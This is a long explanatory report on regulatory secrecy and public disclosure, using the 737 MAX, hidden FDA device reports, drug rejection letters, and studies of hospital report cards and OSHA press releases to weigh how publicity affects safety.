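The FAA removed the dangerous stretch of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. A year later it suspended visual separation between helicopters and planes in the airspace around busy airports. The NTSB also asked it to define a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision. The FAA has replied that it is creating new ways to share such data, according to The Air Current. Sharing within a closed group would help an airline like PSA, but the Army would learn from it only if it belonged to the group.

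### What Boeing left out about the 737 MAX

The FAA already had the evidence about Route 4, but it lacked some of the most important facts about Boeing's 737 MAX. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On each flight, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

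Before the FAA approves a new airliner, the manufacturer analyses how each system could fail and how bad the result would be. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and the public could not read the analyses. On 17 March 2019, Dominic Gates of the Seattle Times described the analysis for the MCAS software. It listed 0.6 degrees as the furthest the software could move the plane's horizontal tail at one time, but Boeing had since raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also did not account for the software starting again after a pilot corrected it. Boeing rated a failure one step below catastrophic, and even that rating should have ruled out relying on a single sensor. Gates had sent these findings to Boeing and the FAA for comment a few days before the second crash.

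The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew Boeing had made the MCAS software more powerful, but that key certification engineers did not. According to a House Transportation Committee investigation published in 2020, Boeing did not disclose that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds.

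If Boeing's analysis had been public, outside engineers might have questioned the use of a single sensor, as Gates's sources did. But the analysis did not include the simulator result, so they could not have learned of it there.

### The December 2018 risk estimate

On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. They assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 planes and fly for 30 to 45 years, and that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly when the software misfired.

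The same figures imply a much smaller risk over a few months. If 4,800 planes fly for 30 years each, they accumulate 144,000 plane-years, and 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 plane-years. Only about 350 of the planes were flying that winter. They would accumulate about 93 plane-years over the next 97 days, the last of which was the day the Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed, so the chance of a crash in that time was roughly 1%.

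This arithmetic may help explain why the FAA thought it had time. In November it had ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The result depends heavily on how many crews would fail to handle the fault. If one crew in ten failed, instead of one in a hundred, the risk over those 97 days would be about 10%. Two Lion Air crews had already faced the fault on consecutive days, and the second had crashed, although neither crew had been told about MCAS.

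The House committee released the estimate at a hearing on 11 December 2019, nine months after regulators had grounded the planes. If the FAA had published it a year earlier, airlines, pilots' unions and foreign regulators could have challenged the assumption about crews or decided for themselves whether to keep flying. After the second crash, several foreign regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did, so some might have acted sooner if they had seen the forecast of 15 crashes. But publication might have made FAA engineers less candid in later estimates.

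### The survey that NASA would not release

Voluntary reports cannot provide an independent measure of how often safety events happen, so NASA once tried to build one. Interviewers for its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) telephoned a random sample of pilots instead of waiting for them to file reports. They asked pilots how much they had flown recently and how often they had experienced particular events, such as near collisions, bird strikes and planes straying onto runways. Dividing events by flying time would give a rate, and repeating the survey would show whether that rate was rising. NASA's contractor interviewed more than 20,000 pilots, mostly from airlines, between 2001 and 2004.

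NASA then did not publish full results, and it refused the Associated Press's request for the data under the Freedom of Information Act. In a 2007 letter, the agency argued that release could damage public confidence in the airlines and hurt them commercially. This differs from the usual argument that secrecy encourages people to keep reporting. The interviews had ended almost three years earlier, and totals for the whole industry would not have exposed any pilot.

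After the refusal made news, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, told Congress that the agency would release the data once it had protected the pilots' identities. Protecting identities was a better reason for caution, because a detailed account of an unusual event can reveal who was flying. NASA released an edited version on 31 December 2007.

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reviewed the project in 2009. It judged that NASA had designed the survey appropriately but that problems with the sample and other matters complicated any analysis. For example, the list from which NASA chose pilots did not represent all pilots equally well, and two pilots could report the same event. Simply adding up the reports might therefore have exaggerated the number of near collisions, so the airlines had some reason to fear misleading headlines. But statisticians did not see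 the data until it was too late to improve the survey. If NASA had published its methods and early results, they could have pointed out these problems while the interviews were still going on.

### What pooled data have helped to fix

Defenders of ASIAS can point to changes that no airline could have brought about alone. The FAA has cited a case in northern California, where pooled data showed that airliners descending toward Oakland repeatedly got warnings about high ground, and the agency changed its procedures there. A single airline, seeing only its own warnings, might have blamed its crews, but warnings from several airlines at the same place suggested that the problem was how controllers were routing planes.

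The airlines supply much of this information voluntarily. Without secrecy, the FAA might lose details that radar does not capture, such as what warnings the crew received. The growth of ASIAS to more than 250 members is consistent with secrecy encouraging companies to share data, though they may also join to see how they compare with others.

After the FAA found the hazard at Oakland, it could have published the location and the number of warnings without naming an airline, so the case does not show that the hazard had to be kept from the public.

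### Which failures publication might have prevented

Publishing the FAA's risk estimate would have had the best chance of preventing the second MAX crash. The estimate was short, its central prediction was easy to understand, and people outside the FAA had the power to ground planes. FAA staff wrote it, so releasing it would not have broken a promise of confidentiality.

There is also a good case for publishing the radar counts near Washington. Radar keeps recording whether or not the results are public, so publishing them would not reduce the number of voluntary reports the FAA receives. PSA, the pilots' union and the Army could have learned how often planes and helicopters came close, and the controllers who wanted to move Route 4 would have had outside allies. Someone would still have had to count the close encounters. Commercial services already sold tracking data that aircraft broadcast,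 but military helicopters, which made most of the helicopter flights near the airport, could fly without broadcasting.

Publishing more individual reports would probably have done less. NASA had already published pilots' accounts of close calls with helicopters near the airport, but Route 4 stayed open. Publication also could not have revealed Boeing's simulator result to the FAA, because Boeing never filed it.

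## What the public misses when medical regulators keep filings private

Boeing never sent the FAA its simulator result, but makers of medical devices sent the Food and Drug Administration millions of reports of malfunctions and injuries that doctors could not look up. The FDA released these reports in 2019, so anyone can now compare what the agency knew with what doctors could see. FDA staff have similarly compared the agency's letters declining to approve drugs with what the companies then told the public.

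### How device reports left the public database

Manufacturers have to tell the FDA when their medical devices malfunction or may have caused a death or serious injury. Most of these reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and engineers search for signs of safety problems. The agency now receives over two million reports a year, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*.

In 1997 the FDA began a programme called alternative summary reporting. Manufacturers could ask for an exemption from filing individual reports about a well-known problem with a particular device, and instead send the agency a spreadsheet at regular intervals. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, explained in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that about 15 people had to review thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. With a spreadsheet,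 they could look for new problems or sudden rises in old ones.

Kessler recalled that the programme covered only a few devices at first and that the list of them was public. By 2019 the FDA would not provide a complete list. It had granted 108 exemptions, according to the *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, issued that June by Shuren, the head of its device centre. Manufacturers filed 431,000 summary reports in 2014 and 481,000 in 2017, for products including breathing machines and heart pumps. They were supposed to report deaths to MAUDE, except for some involving heart valves implanted at least five years earlier. But KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* counted 176 deaths in the summary reports, and about a third of those deaths did not fit the exception.

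Few people outside the programme knew about it. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then commissioner between 2015 and 2017, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of it.

### What a surgeon would have found

A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals the edges. If it fails on a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE for similar cases and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

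In 2016, the FDA's public device database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 went into the agency's internal files. A surgeon who searched MAUDE for that year's stapler reports would have found fewer than 1% of them.

Manufacturers also filed stapler reports under "staples", which experts said was another name for the same problem. The FDA received nearly 110,000 reports across the two categories from 2011 through 2018, and more than 56,000 of them were not public, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. A surgeon who searched for both words would have found more reports but still missed about half.

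The missing reports described malfunctions rather than deaths. ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers* divides the combined total into 412 deaths, 11,181 serious injuries and 98,404 malfunctions. Without the 56,000 hidden reports, the public record contained about one death for every 100 malfunctions, compared with one for every 240 in the FDA's full files. The public record made stapler failures look rarer and deadlier than the full files did. A surgeon deciding whether to keep a clamp ready needs to know how often staplers fail as well as how often a failure kills.

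Specialists could learn that surgical staplers were dangerous without knowing about the summary reports. ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical technology, put staplers on its annual list of the ten worst hazards in 2010 and 2017, although none of its device experts knew about the reports. An FDA official, S. Lori Brown, had counted more than 5,100 of those reports in a 2004 journal article, but the FDA kept staplers in its lowest-risk class until 2021.

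Confidentiality can also limit what the FDA can do about a device. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) explains that when the agency moves a device into a stricter class, the scientific evidence it relies on must be publicly available, which excludes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Under this rule, the FDA can learn of a dangerous device from confidential evidence but cannot use that evidence to justify a stricter classification.

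### What the FDA released and changed

The FDA began shrinking the summary programme before the press reported on it. In 2017 it revoked most of the exemptions and told the remaining manufacturers to file a public "companion" report each quarter, giving the number of events in the spreadsheet. KFF Health News published its investigation on 7 March 2019. According to KFF Health News, Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, said afterwards that he had no immediate plans to release the data but that the matter was under review.

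In June the agency ended the programme, revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and posted the files. These contain more than six million records going back to 1999, some of which only update earlier ones.

The timing makes it hard to say how much the press influenced these changes. Staplers became ineligible for the hidden system in February 2019, before the article appeared, but KFF Health News had been requesting records since September 2018. The FDA proposed moving staplers to a stricter regulatory class in April 2019, and its advisers unanimously agreed in May.

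The old summary reports are still not in MAUDE. The FDA offers them as large separate files, so a surgeon has to know they exist before looking for them. A newer programme lets makers of more than 5,600 types of device report malfunctions in quarterly summaries, but these are public and are not allowed to include deaths or serious injuries.

KFF Health News also found other kinds of exemptions. A maker of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, could file one public "injury" report and attach a private spreadsheet of injuries alleged in lawsuits. In one case the spreadsheet listed 1,175 injuries, which anyone counting public reports would have counted as one. The maker of the da Vinci surgical robot got the same kind of exemption a few months after Marty Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins, complained in 2013 about how few robot injuries were reported to the FDA. The company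 then covered about 1,400 alleged injuries in a single report.

### What drug companies leave out

When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the drug's deficiencies and often describes what might fix them. The FDA long treated these letters as confidential, so the public usually learned about them only from the company.

In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, published in the BMJ in June 2015, Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues tested how much of the letters' content the companies made public. The study covered 61 letters issued between August 2008 and June 2013, 48 for conventional drugs and 13 for biologics, according to Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*. If a company received several letters about one application, the researchers used only the first.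 They divided each letter into separate statements and checked which of these had a match in the company's press release.

| Content of the FDA's letters | How much the press releases passed on |
|---|---|
| All statements | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug works | 30 of 191 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| Calls for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 19 of 32 letters (59%) |
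| Higher death rates among patients who took the drug | 1 of 7 letters |

The Rheumatologist reports that companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and that the releases for another 13 matched nothing in the letters. For the other 37, the company disclosed at least one point from the letter.

The study measured what the press releases omitted, not whether they contradicted the letters. Lurie described the statements in the releases as "typically accurate" but incomplete, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2015). The 14% figure needs some caution because a short press release isn't expected to repeat every point in a technical letter, and the count weights minor and serious points equally. Six of the seven announcements omitted higher death rates, which is harder to excuse, though seven is a small number.

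The researchers worked for the FDA, which wanted more freedom to publish, and Karst and Torrente, who write for a blog on FDA law, called the study part of a campaign to release the letters. But a later FDA study, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when the agency refuses to review an application at all. Companies announced only 16 of 103 such refusals and disclosed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons.

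### The FDA starts publishing its letters

Makary, the surgeon who had complained about the robot reports, later became FDA commissioner. On 10 July 2025 the agency posted more than 200 complete response letters and called this "radical transparency". All of the letters concerned drugs it had since approved, and most were already on its website (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*). The letters could show why approvals get delayed, but they revealed nothing about drugs that never reached the market.

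The next batch, released in September 2025, contained 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) describes it as the first public release of such letters. The FDA also promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them.

The FDA stopped publishing drug rejection letters in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company filed a citizen petition, a formal request that the agency change its practice. The company's lawyers, Covington & Burling, argued that the FDA should involve companies more in each disclosure and redact all confidential information. The same month, Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to release what the letters contain. The FDA had also proposed a rule to end its presumption that the existence of an application is a commercial secret. On 10 July 2026, after Makary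 had left, the agency posted 14 more letters, the oldest from 23 April, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused April* (2026).

This record is too short and interrupted to show whether publication changes what companies say, but researchers could find out by repeating the 2015 comparison. If companies write fuller press releases when they expect the FDA to publish the letter, the releases from late 2025 should match more of the letters' statements than the older ones did. Researchers could also compare announcements from companies that received letters during the pause, since those companies could not be sure anyone would check.

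### Why a partial record can mislead more than none

Suppose surgeons use stapler A and stapler B in a million operations each. Stapler A jams 15,000 times and stapler B 10,000 times. The maker of A has an exemption, so only 100 of its failures appear in the public database, while all of B's do. A surgeon who trusts the database will always pick A, the worse stapler, whereas a surgeon without a database would have no reason to prefer either and might pick the better one half the time.

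Until July 2017, Medtronic, which owned the leading stapler brand, filed some of its reports privately under an exemption. Ethicon, its main rival, said it had never used one. The reports do not show which company made the safer stapler, but the public counts would have favoured Medtronic either way. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out only the public reports to win over a doctor.

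In economic theory, selective disclosure should not fool anyone. If buyers know that every company holds a full record of its failures, the company with the best record will publish it. The second-best company will then publish too, so that buyers do not group it with the worst, and so on. Buyers will assume that any company that still publishes nothing is hiding a bad record.

The argument depends on readers knowing what a company has kept back. Doctors could not be suspicious of missing stapler reports if they had never heard of the summary programme. Investors who read that a drug company has received a letter from the FDA at least know that the letter exists, but they don't know whether it contains three objections or thirty. The letters in the 2015 study contained about eleven statements on average, and the median company passed on one, according to Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential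 Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015). A press release that accurately describes one objection may give readers a more confident but less accurate view of the letter than an announcement that gives no reasons.

Companies also have some reason to disclose a regulator's call for a new trial but omit a finding that more patients died while taking the drug. The call for a trial is hard to hide, because the company has to recruit patients and explain the delay to investors, and it sounds like a request for more evidence rather than a verdict on the drug. The finding about deaths is easier to leave out and more damaging to admit.

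### How well the case for secrecy holds up

Commercial confidentiality does little to justify hiding the device reports. The FDA says it did not publish them before 2019 because their format was incompatible with MAUDE. The files it eventually posted identify the manufacturer, the model and the type of problem. Rivals could not learn how to build a stapler from a count of those that jammed. Publishing the count might reduce the manufacturer's sales, but that is a different kind of harm from revealing its designs.

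The argument for confidentiality is stronger for drug letters, which can discuss manufacturing methods or the design of a trial. A company that has paid for a failed trial may not want competitors to learn from it for free. But the FDA says companies repeat one another's failures when they cannot see them, and gives this as a reason to publish. Redaction can protect a manufacturing method without hiding a higher death rate, but it takes work. Gottlieb cited that work when he backed away from publishing the letters in 2018, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News. The European Medicines Agency, however, has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug.

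Patient privacy justifies removing names and other identifying details, but seldom justifies withholding a whole file. The FDA already deletes the identities of the people and hospitals that report to MAUDE. However, removing identifying details makes duplicate reports harder to spot. Abbott, which makes a device for leaking heart valves, said it needed an exemption partly because the patient registry it used contained no identifiers, so it could not tell whether it was reporting the same case twice.

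Device reports can raise false alarms. Like reports from pilots and hospitals, they cannot give a failure rate, because many failures go unreported. The FDA also warns that nobody has verified that the device caused each injury, and that the reports do not show how often doctors use the device. A widely used device can therefore collect more reports than a dangerous one. Some commenters on the stapler rule asked the FDA to weigh the failures against the large number of operations.

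But secrecy can cause false alarms too. Medtronic publicly reported 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Anyone who took the public count at face value would have thought the staples had become much more dangerous. The FDA also allowed summary reporting only for problems it considered well understood, so fear that the public would misread these reports was an odd reason to withhold them.

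Summaries did free FDA staff to spend more time on less familiar risks. The newer programme keeps much of that benefit and makes the summaries public.

The jump in Medtronic's figures also bears on whether publicity makes companies less candid. The company kept filing large numbers of staple reports after they became public. But the law required it to report, and surgeons and hospitals could report the same failures themselves. Neither pressure would apply to an engineer's private doubt about a design.

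## How publicity changes safety behaviour

Medtronic's figures cannot show whether publicity made staplers safer. To test this, researchers need to compare firms that received news about themselves privately with firms that received the same kind of news and had it made public. Hospitals in Wisconsin provided a close version of this comparison in 2001.

### Public and private report cards in Wisconsin

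In the autumn of 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison that buys health care jointly, published a report called *QualityCounts* on 24 hospitals. It rated each hospital better than expected, as expected or worse than expected, based on how many patients died or had complications. It gave separate ratings for surgery, non-surgical care, hip and knee operations, heart care and maternity care, and listed the hospitals from best to worst. The report went out with the Madison newspaper, employers sent it to workers' homes, and libraries had copies.

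*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared these 24 hospitals with Wisconsin's 98 other general hospitals. The researchers randomly chose some of the 98 to receive a private report on their own performance, while the rest received nothing. The 24 with a public report were not chosen at random, because the Alliance had rated the hospitals in its own territory. After dropping seven hospitals with inadequate data, the researchers give a total of 115, but their table of hospital characteristics lists only 111, of which 24 had a public report, 41 had a private one and 46 had none.

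Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler surveyed the hospitals' chief executives, medical directors and quality directors about nine months after the report came out. In *Hospital Performance Reports* (2005), they then looked at how patients had fared over two years.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
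| Hospitals with low maternity scores that were working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with low maternity scores in 2001 that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | two-thirds of 15 | almost two-thirds of 12 |

Hospitals saw bleeding after delivery as a major cause of low maternity scores. Hospitals that received private reports knew as much about their own results as those whose reports were made public, yet most of the low scorers in the private group reported no effort to reduce this bleeding.

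The three groups had put most of their effort into the same things, such as pain control and preventing falls. The public group did more than the others only in the areas that *QualityCounts* covered. If these hospitals had simply cared more about quality, they would probably have done more in other areas too. The pattern also suggests that managers concentrate on whatever a report measures, which is a problem if the report measures the wrong things.

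The evidence on patients' health is weaker. Among all hospitals with maternity scores, about a third of the public group improved significantly over two years, compared with about a quarter of the private group. When the researchers adjusted for hospital size and for how much the scores varied, the two groups improved by about the same amount, and both did better than hospitals without a report. Most of the discrepancy between the unadjusted and adjusted results came from one large public-report hospital whose rating had fallen. Without that hospital, the public group again improved more than the private group, but excluding a hospital after seeing its result gives the finding only weak support. The more striking comparison in the table depends on only eight public-report hospitals.

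The study has other weaknesses. The Alliance had been pressing its local hospitals to improve before 2001, so they may have been readier to act. Only 5% of the public group started with a better-than-expected maternity rating, against 21% of the private group and 26% of the rest. Those differences were not statistically significant, but they may have left the public group more room to improve. The study also relied on hospitals' descriptions of their own efforts. Three-quarters of the people surveyed in the public group replied, compared with about half in the group without reports. The descriptions were probably informative, though, because public-report hospitals whose maternity ratings rose had listed an average of 5.7 activities, compared with 2.6 for those whose ratings stayed the same.

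Managers at the low-scoring public hospitals expected the report to hurt their image but not their market share. They were right about market share, as Hibbard and colleagues examined 2,234 hospital stays by people insured through the Alliance's members and found no shift towards the better hospitals or away from the worse ones. Only 10% of the people who had come across the report used it to choose or recommend a hospital in the following two years, though almost half had talked to others about it. Most doctors in the area worked with a single hospital, so patients who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors too. Patients elsewhere might have moved more readily.

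Publicity also angered hospitals. People at the public-report hospitals thought the report was less accurate than people in the other two groups did, and those at hospitals with the worst maternity scores had the lowest opinion of its accuracy. They still acted on the report, and they could not withhold the data because a state agency already collected the records used for the ratings. A regulator that depends on firms to volunteer information might receive less of it if publicity angered them.

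### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of eight million American workplaces in 2016. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not make these thresholds public, so employers had little chance to aim for a penalty just below them.

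In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the thresholds as a natural experiment. A factory fined $41,000 probably resembles one fined $39,000, except that it is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. If inspectors later find fewer violations among the first factory's neighbours than among the second's, the news coverage is a likely reason.

Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces in the same sector and within five kilometres of the penalised workplace when the original penalty was just above the threshold for a press release. This understates the effect of a press release, because OSHA followed its own rule loosely and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives a reduction of about 1.7 violations, or 73% of the average of 2.3. The estimate is imprecise, since Johnson's standard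 error of 0.64 gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from a reduction of about 0.4 violations to one larger than the average of 2.3. The effect was smaller within 50 kilometres, at about 0.7 fewer violations.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. In an earlier draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2017) put the number at 40 or more. For that draft, Johnson counted only inspected workplaces within five kilometres, about 20 for each press release, and estimated that each improved at least twice as much as it would have after an inspection of its own. In slides for a 2022 talk of the same name, Johnson reported a figure of more than 200 alongside an effect that reached 50 kilometres. The larger number therefore probably comes from counting workplaces over a wider area. Press releases cannot replace inspections,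 because OSHA has to inspect a workplace before it has anything to announce.

In the draft, groups of neighbouring workplaces also had about 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers over three years when the original penalty was above the threshold. Planned inspections did not fall, so OSHA had not simply stopped visiting. This suggests that the lower number of violations reflected more than tidier paperwork.

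News of a large fine may have made employers fear OSHA's inspectors rather than bad publicity. If neighbouring employers thought OSHA was cracking down on the kinds of violation described in the press release, they might have fixed only those, but Johnson found that they improved just as much on others. They may still have feared OSHA more generally, though that would not easily explain why only places with strong unions improved.

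OSHA's inspection results were public, and Johnson downloaded them from the agency's website. His study therefore compares violations in a little-read public record with violations reported in the local news. The same difference may help explain why NASA's public database led to so little action on helicopters near Washington. A regulator that publishes a confidential file on its website may see little change in conduct if nobody tells the people who could respond to it.

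### Notices about drinking water

A 1996 federal law required water suppliers to send customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of drinking-water rules. In Massachusetts, existing suppliers had to deliver the first report by October 1999, according to the state Department of Environmental Protection's *Public Notification Requirements*. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) examined violations at 517 of the state's water systems from 1990 to 2003 in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*. They estimate that larger utilities, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44%.

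Households can rarely choose another water company, so the threat of losing customers probably doesn't explain the improvement. Utilities may have wanted to avoid complaints, or embarrassment in front of people who could vote for local officials. The result is less certain than Johnson's, because large utilities differ from small ones in other ways and may have had other reasons to improve in the same years, such as better equipment or new rules.

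The authorities in these three studies got their facts from hospital records, government inspectors and water measurements, rather than from firms' candid opinions of their own risks. The studies can therefore show that publicity changes conduct once a problem is on record, but they cannot show whether firms would still have recorded the problem if they had expected publicity and been free to leave it out.

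### Who responds to bad news

The three studies give little support to the common explanation that publicity works through customers. Wisconsin's patients did not switch hospitals, and most water customers had no way to switch suppliers. Competition may have little effect on hospitals even where patients have a choice. *Effect of market competition on hospital performance for heart failure* (2011) found only small differences in performance between more and less competitive markets. Business customers may react faster, because a large buyer can change suppliers with one decision and has its own reputation to protect. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA issued a press release about the manufacturer's safety violations.

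The Wisconsin study gives more support to reputation as an explanation. People who had seen the report were more likely than others to know which local hospitals had done well or badly, and some of this knowledge lasted for two years. Hospital managers may care about their hospital's reputation out of professional pride, but a bad reputation can also cost money. The hospitals around Madison raised an average of $250,000 a year from donors, and they had to recruit doctors and nurses. The study cannot separate pride from these practical worries.

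Pressure from workers is the best-supported explanation for the OSHA results. Johnson divided counties by how many of their inspected workplaces had unions. In the more unionised half, a press release reduced violations at workplaces within ten kilometres by about 1.8, but it had no measurable effect in the other half. An employer with a strong union nearby may expect its workers to demand repairs or higher pay once they read about a neighbour's violations. Unionised counties may differ in other ways, but the result held when Johnson compared states with different union laws.

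Workers can also tell the regulator what their employer has left out. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) found that whistleblower tips rose by about 15% at nearby workplaces in the same industry after an OSHA press release. The effect was stronger when the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme or when the news media covered it. The extra tips led to more inspections, more detected violations and fewer injuries. Johnson's finding of fewer violations is compatible with this. His result also appeared in inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, so it reflects what employers fixed, while a tip sends inspectors to a place where somebody already knows of a problem.

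This effect on staff could matter a great deal for confidential filings. An engineer at the ventilator company might tell the regulator about the suspect seal after reading that a rival hid a similar fault and that the regulator protects whistleblowers. The regulator can publicise the rival's case without making every company's filings public.

None of these studies tested the effect of pressure from investors. The Alliance's area had no for-profit hospitals, and Johnson did not examine share prices. Published bank enforcement orders would be better evidence, because shareholders and large depositors can read them. The studies also did not measure lawsuits or pressure from politicians, though either might have influenced the water utilities.

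Feedback does not require publicity. The Hospitalist lists it alongside reputation and market share as a way hospital reporting might improve care, since doctors who learn that their colleagues do better may want to catch up. Wisconsin hospitals that received private reports improved in the adjusted analysis, which gives this explanation some support. A confidential system could keep this benefit by showing each firm how it compares with the others, as ASIAS does for airlines.

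### When surgeons avoid the sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery to help patients choose and to make surgeons more careful. But surgeons can also lower their death rates by refusing to operate on people who are likely to die.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year who need a bypass. Of these, 800 are moderately ill, and 1% of them die after surgery. The other 200 are very ill, and 10% of them die after surgery. If the hospital operates on everyone, 28 patients die (8 + 20) and its published death rate is 2.8%.

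Now suppose the hospital's surgeons turn away 150 of the very ill patients. They operate on the other 850 people, of whom 8 + 5 = 13 die, so the published death rate falls from 2.8% to 1.5%. The 150 patients they turned away get a less effective treatment, and 24 of them (16%) die, compared with the 15 who would have died with surgery. In total, 37 people die rather than 28.

States try to prevent this by adjusting death rates for how ill the patients were. If the adjustment correctly predicts that 10% of the very ill will die, the hospital gains nothing by turning them away, because its deaths match the prediction either way. But a surgeon may notice frailty that isn't in the state's records. The state might then expect only 6% of the very ill to die. If the hospital operates on everyone, the state predicts 20 deaths and the actual 28 are 40% more than predicted. If the hospital turns the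 very ill away, the state predicts 11 deaths and the actual 13 are only 18% more, so the hospital still looks better for refusing them.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this behaviour in New York and Pennsylvania, using national data on Medicare patients at risk of needing heart surgery. The data had to include patients who did not have an operation, because data on surgical patients alone would miss those whom surgeons had turned away.

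Dranove and colleagues found that public report cards led hospitals to perform fewer bypasses on severely ill patients and to give them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. The report cards also improved the match between patients and hospitals, but on balance spending rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done harm "at least in the short run". The long-term effect could differ, because surgeons can start refusing patients at once, whereas a hospital may need years to improve its operations.

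Hospitals can also improve their scores by changing how they record patients' conditions. More accurate coding is good, but it does not make deliveries safer. When Hibbard and colleagues asked how scores would improve by the next public report, 62% of the public-report hospitals named efforts to improve care, but 15% expected improvement only from changes in coding.

Publicity causes both the good and bad responses to report cards. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) points out that research finds both patient selection and better care when report cards are public, and that hospitals have less reason to select patients when outsiders don't see their scores. A private system would avoid much of the harm, but it might also lose much of the pressure to improve.

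### Whether patients and workers end up safer

The evidence that publicity prompts organisations to act is stronger than the evidence that it makes people safer. According to a review article in The Hospitalist, nearly a dozen studies have examined whether public reporting leads hospitals to start improvement work, and they show fairly consistently that it does. The article treats the Wisconsin study as representative. Studies of deaths are less consistent. Hibbard and colleagues noted that by 2003 some studies had found that hospital mortality fell after the release of performance data, while others had found no effect. Most of these studies compared the same hospitals before and after publication, so they could not separate the effect of publicity from that of better medicine.

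The workplace studies come closer to showing an effect on health. Johnson found fewer serious injuries near publicised workplaces, and Heese and Leonelli more recently also linked OSHA's press releases to fewer injuries. Employers may have fewer opportunities than surgeons to improve their figures by choosing whom to serve. A factory can refuse a dangerous order, but it still has to guard its machines, and inspectors can check whether it has.

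Publicity can also have no effect. From 2011 the US Department of Education published annual lists of the colleges with the largest increases in tuition and in the price students actually paid. *Name and Shame* (Baker, 2020) compared colleges on either side of the cutoff for inclusion and found no consistent effect on affordability or enrolment, even though the lists used a common measure and colleges have some control over their prices. Perhaps too few students read the lists or could act on them. Baker also describes the lists as a low-stakes policy.

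### When publicity works

Readers need measures that let them compare firms. *QualityCounts* made it obvious which hospitals performed worst, and Hibbard and colleagues think this was necessary for its effect. Agreeing on such measures is hard. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied hospital report cards that employers had created in eleven communities and found that their effects varied greatly. Some had less influence because hospitals and employers fought over the goals, the methods and whether to publish. The problem is more basic for public AI safety disclosures when each developer chooses its own tests.

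Somebody who reads the information must also be able to respond. OSHA's press releases worked where unions were strong, and had a larger effect where the main newspaper was small and local, and so more likely to report them. The audience could be as small as a few large buyers or the workers at the plant next door. Firms also have to believe that people will look again. The Wisconsin hospitals expected another public report within about two years, and most of the low scorers thought they would do better in it, though the Alliance never published one.

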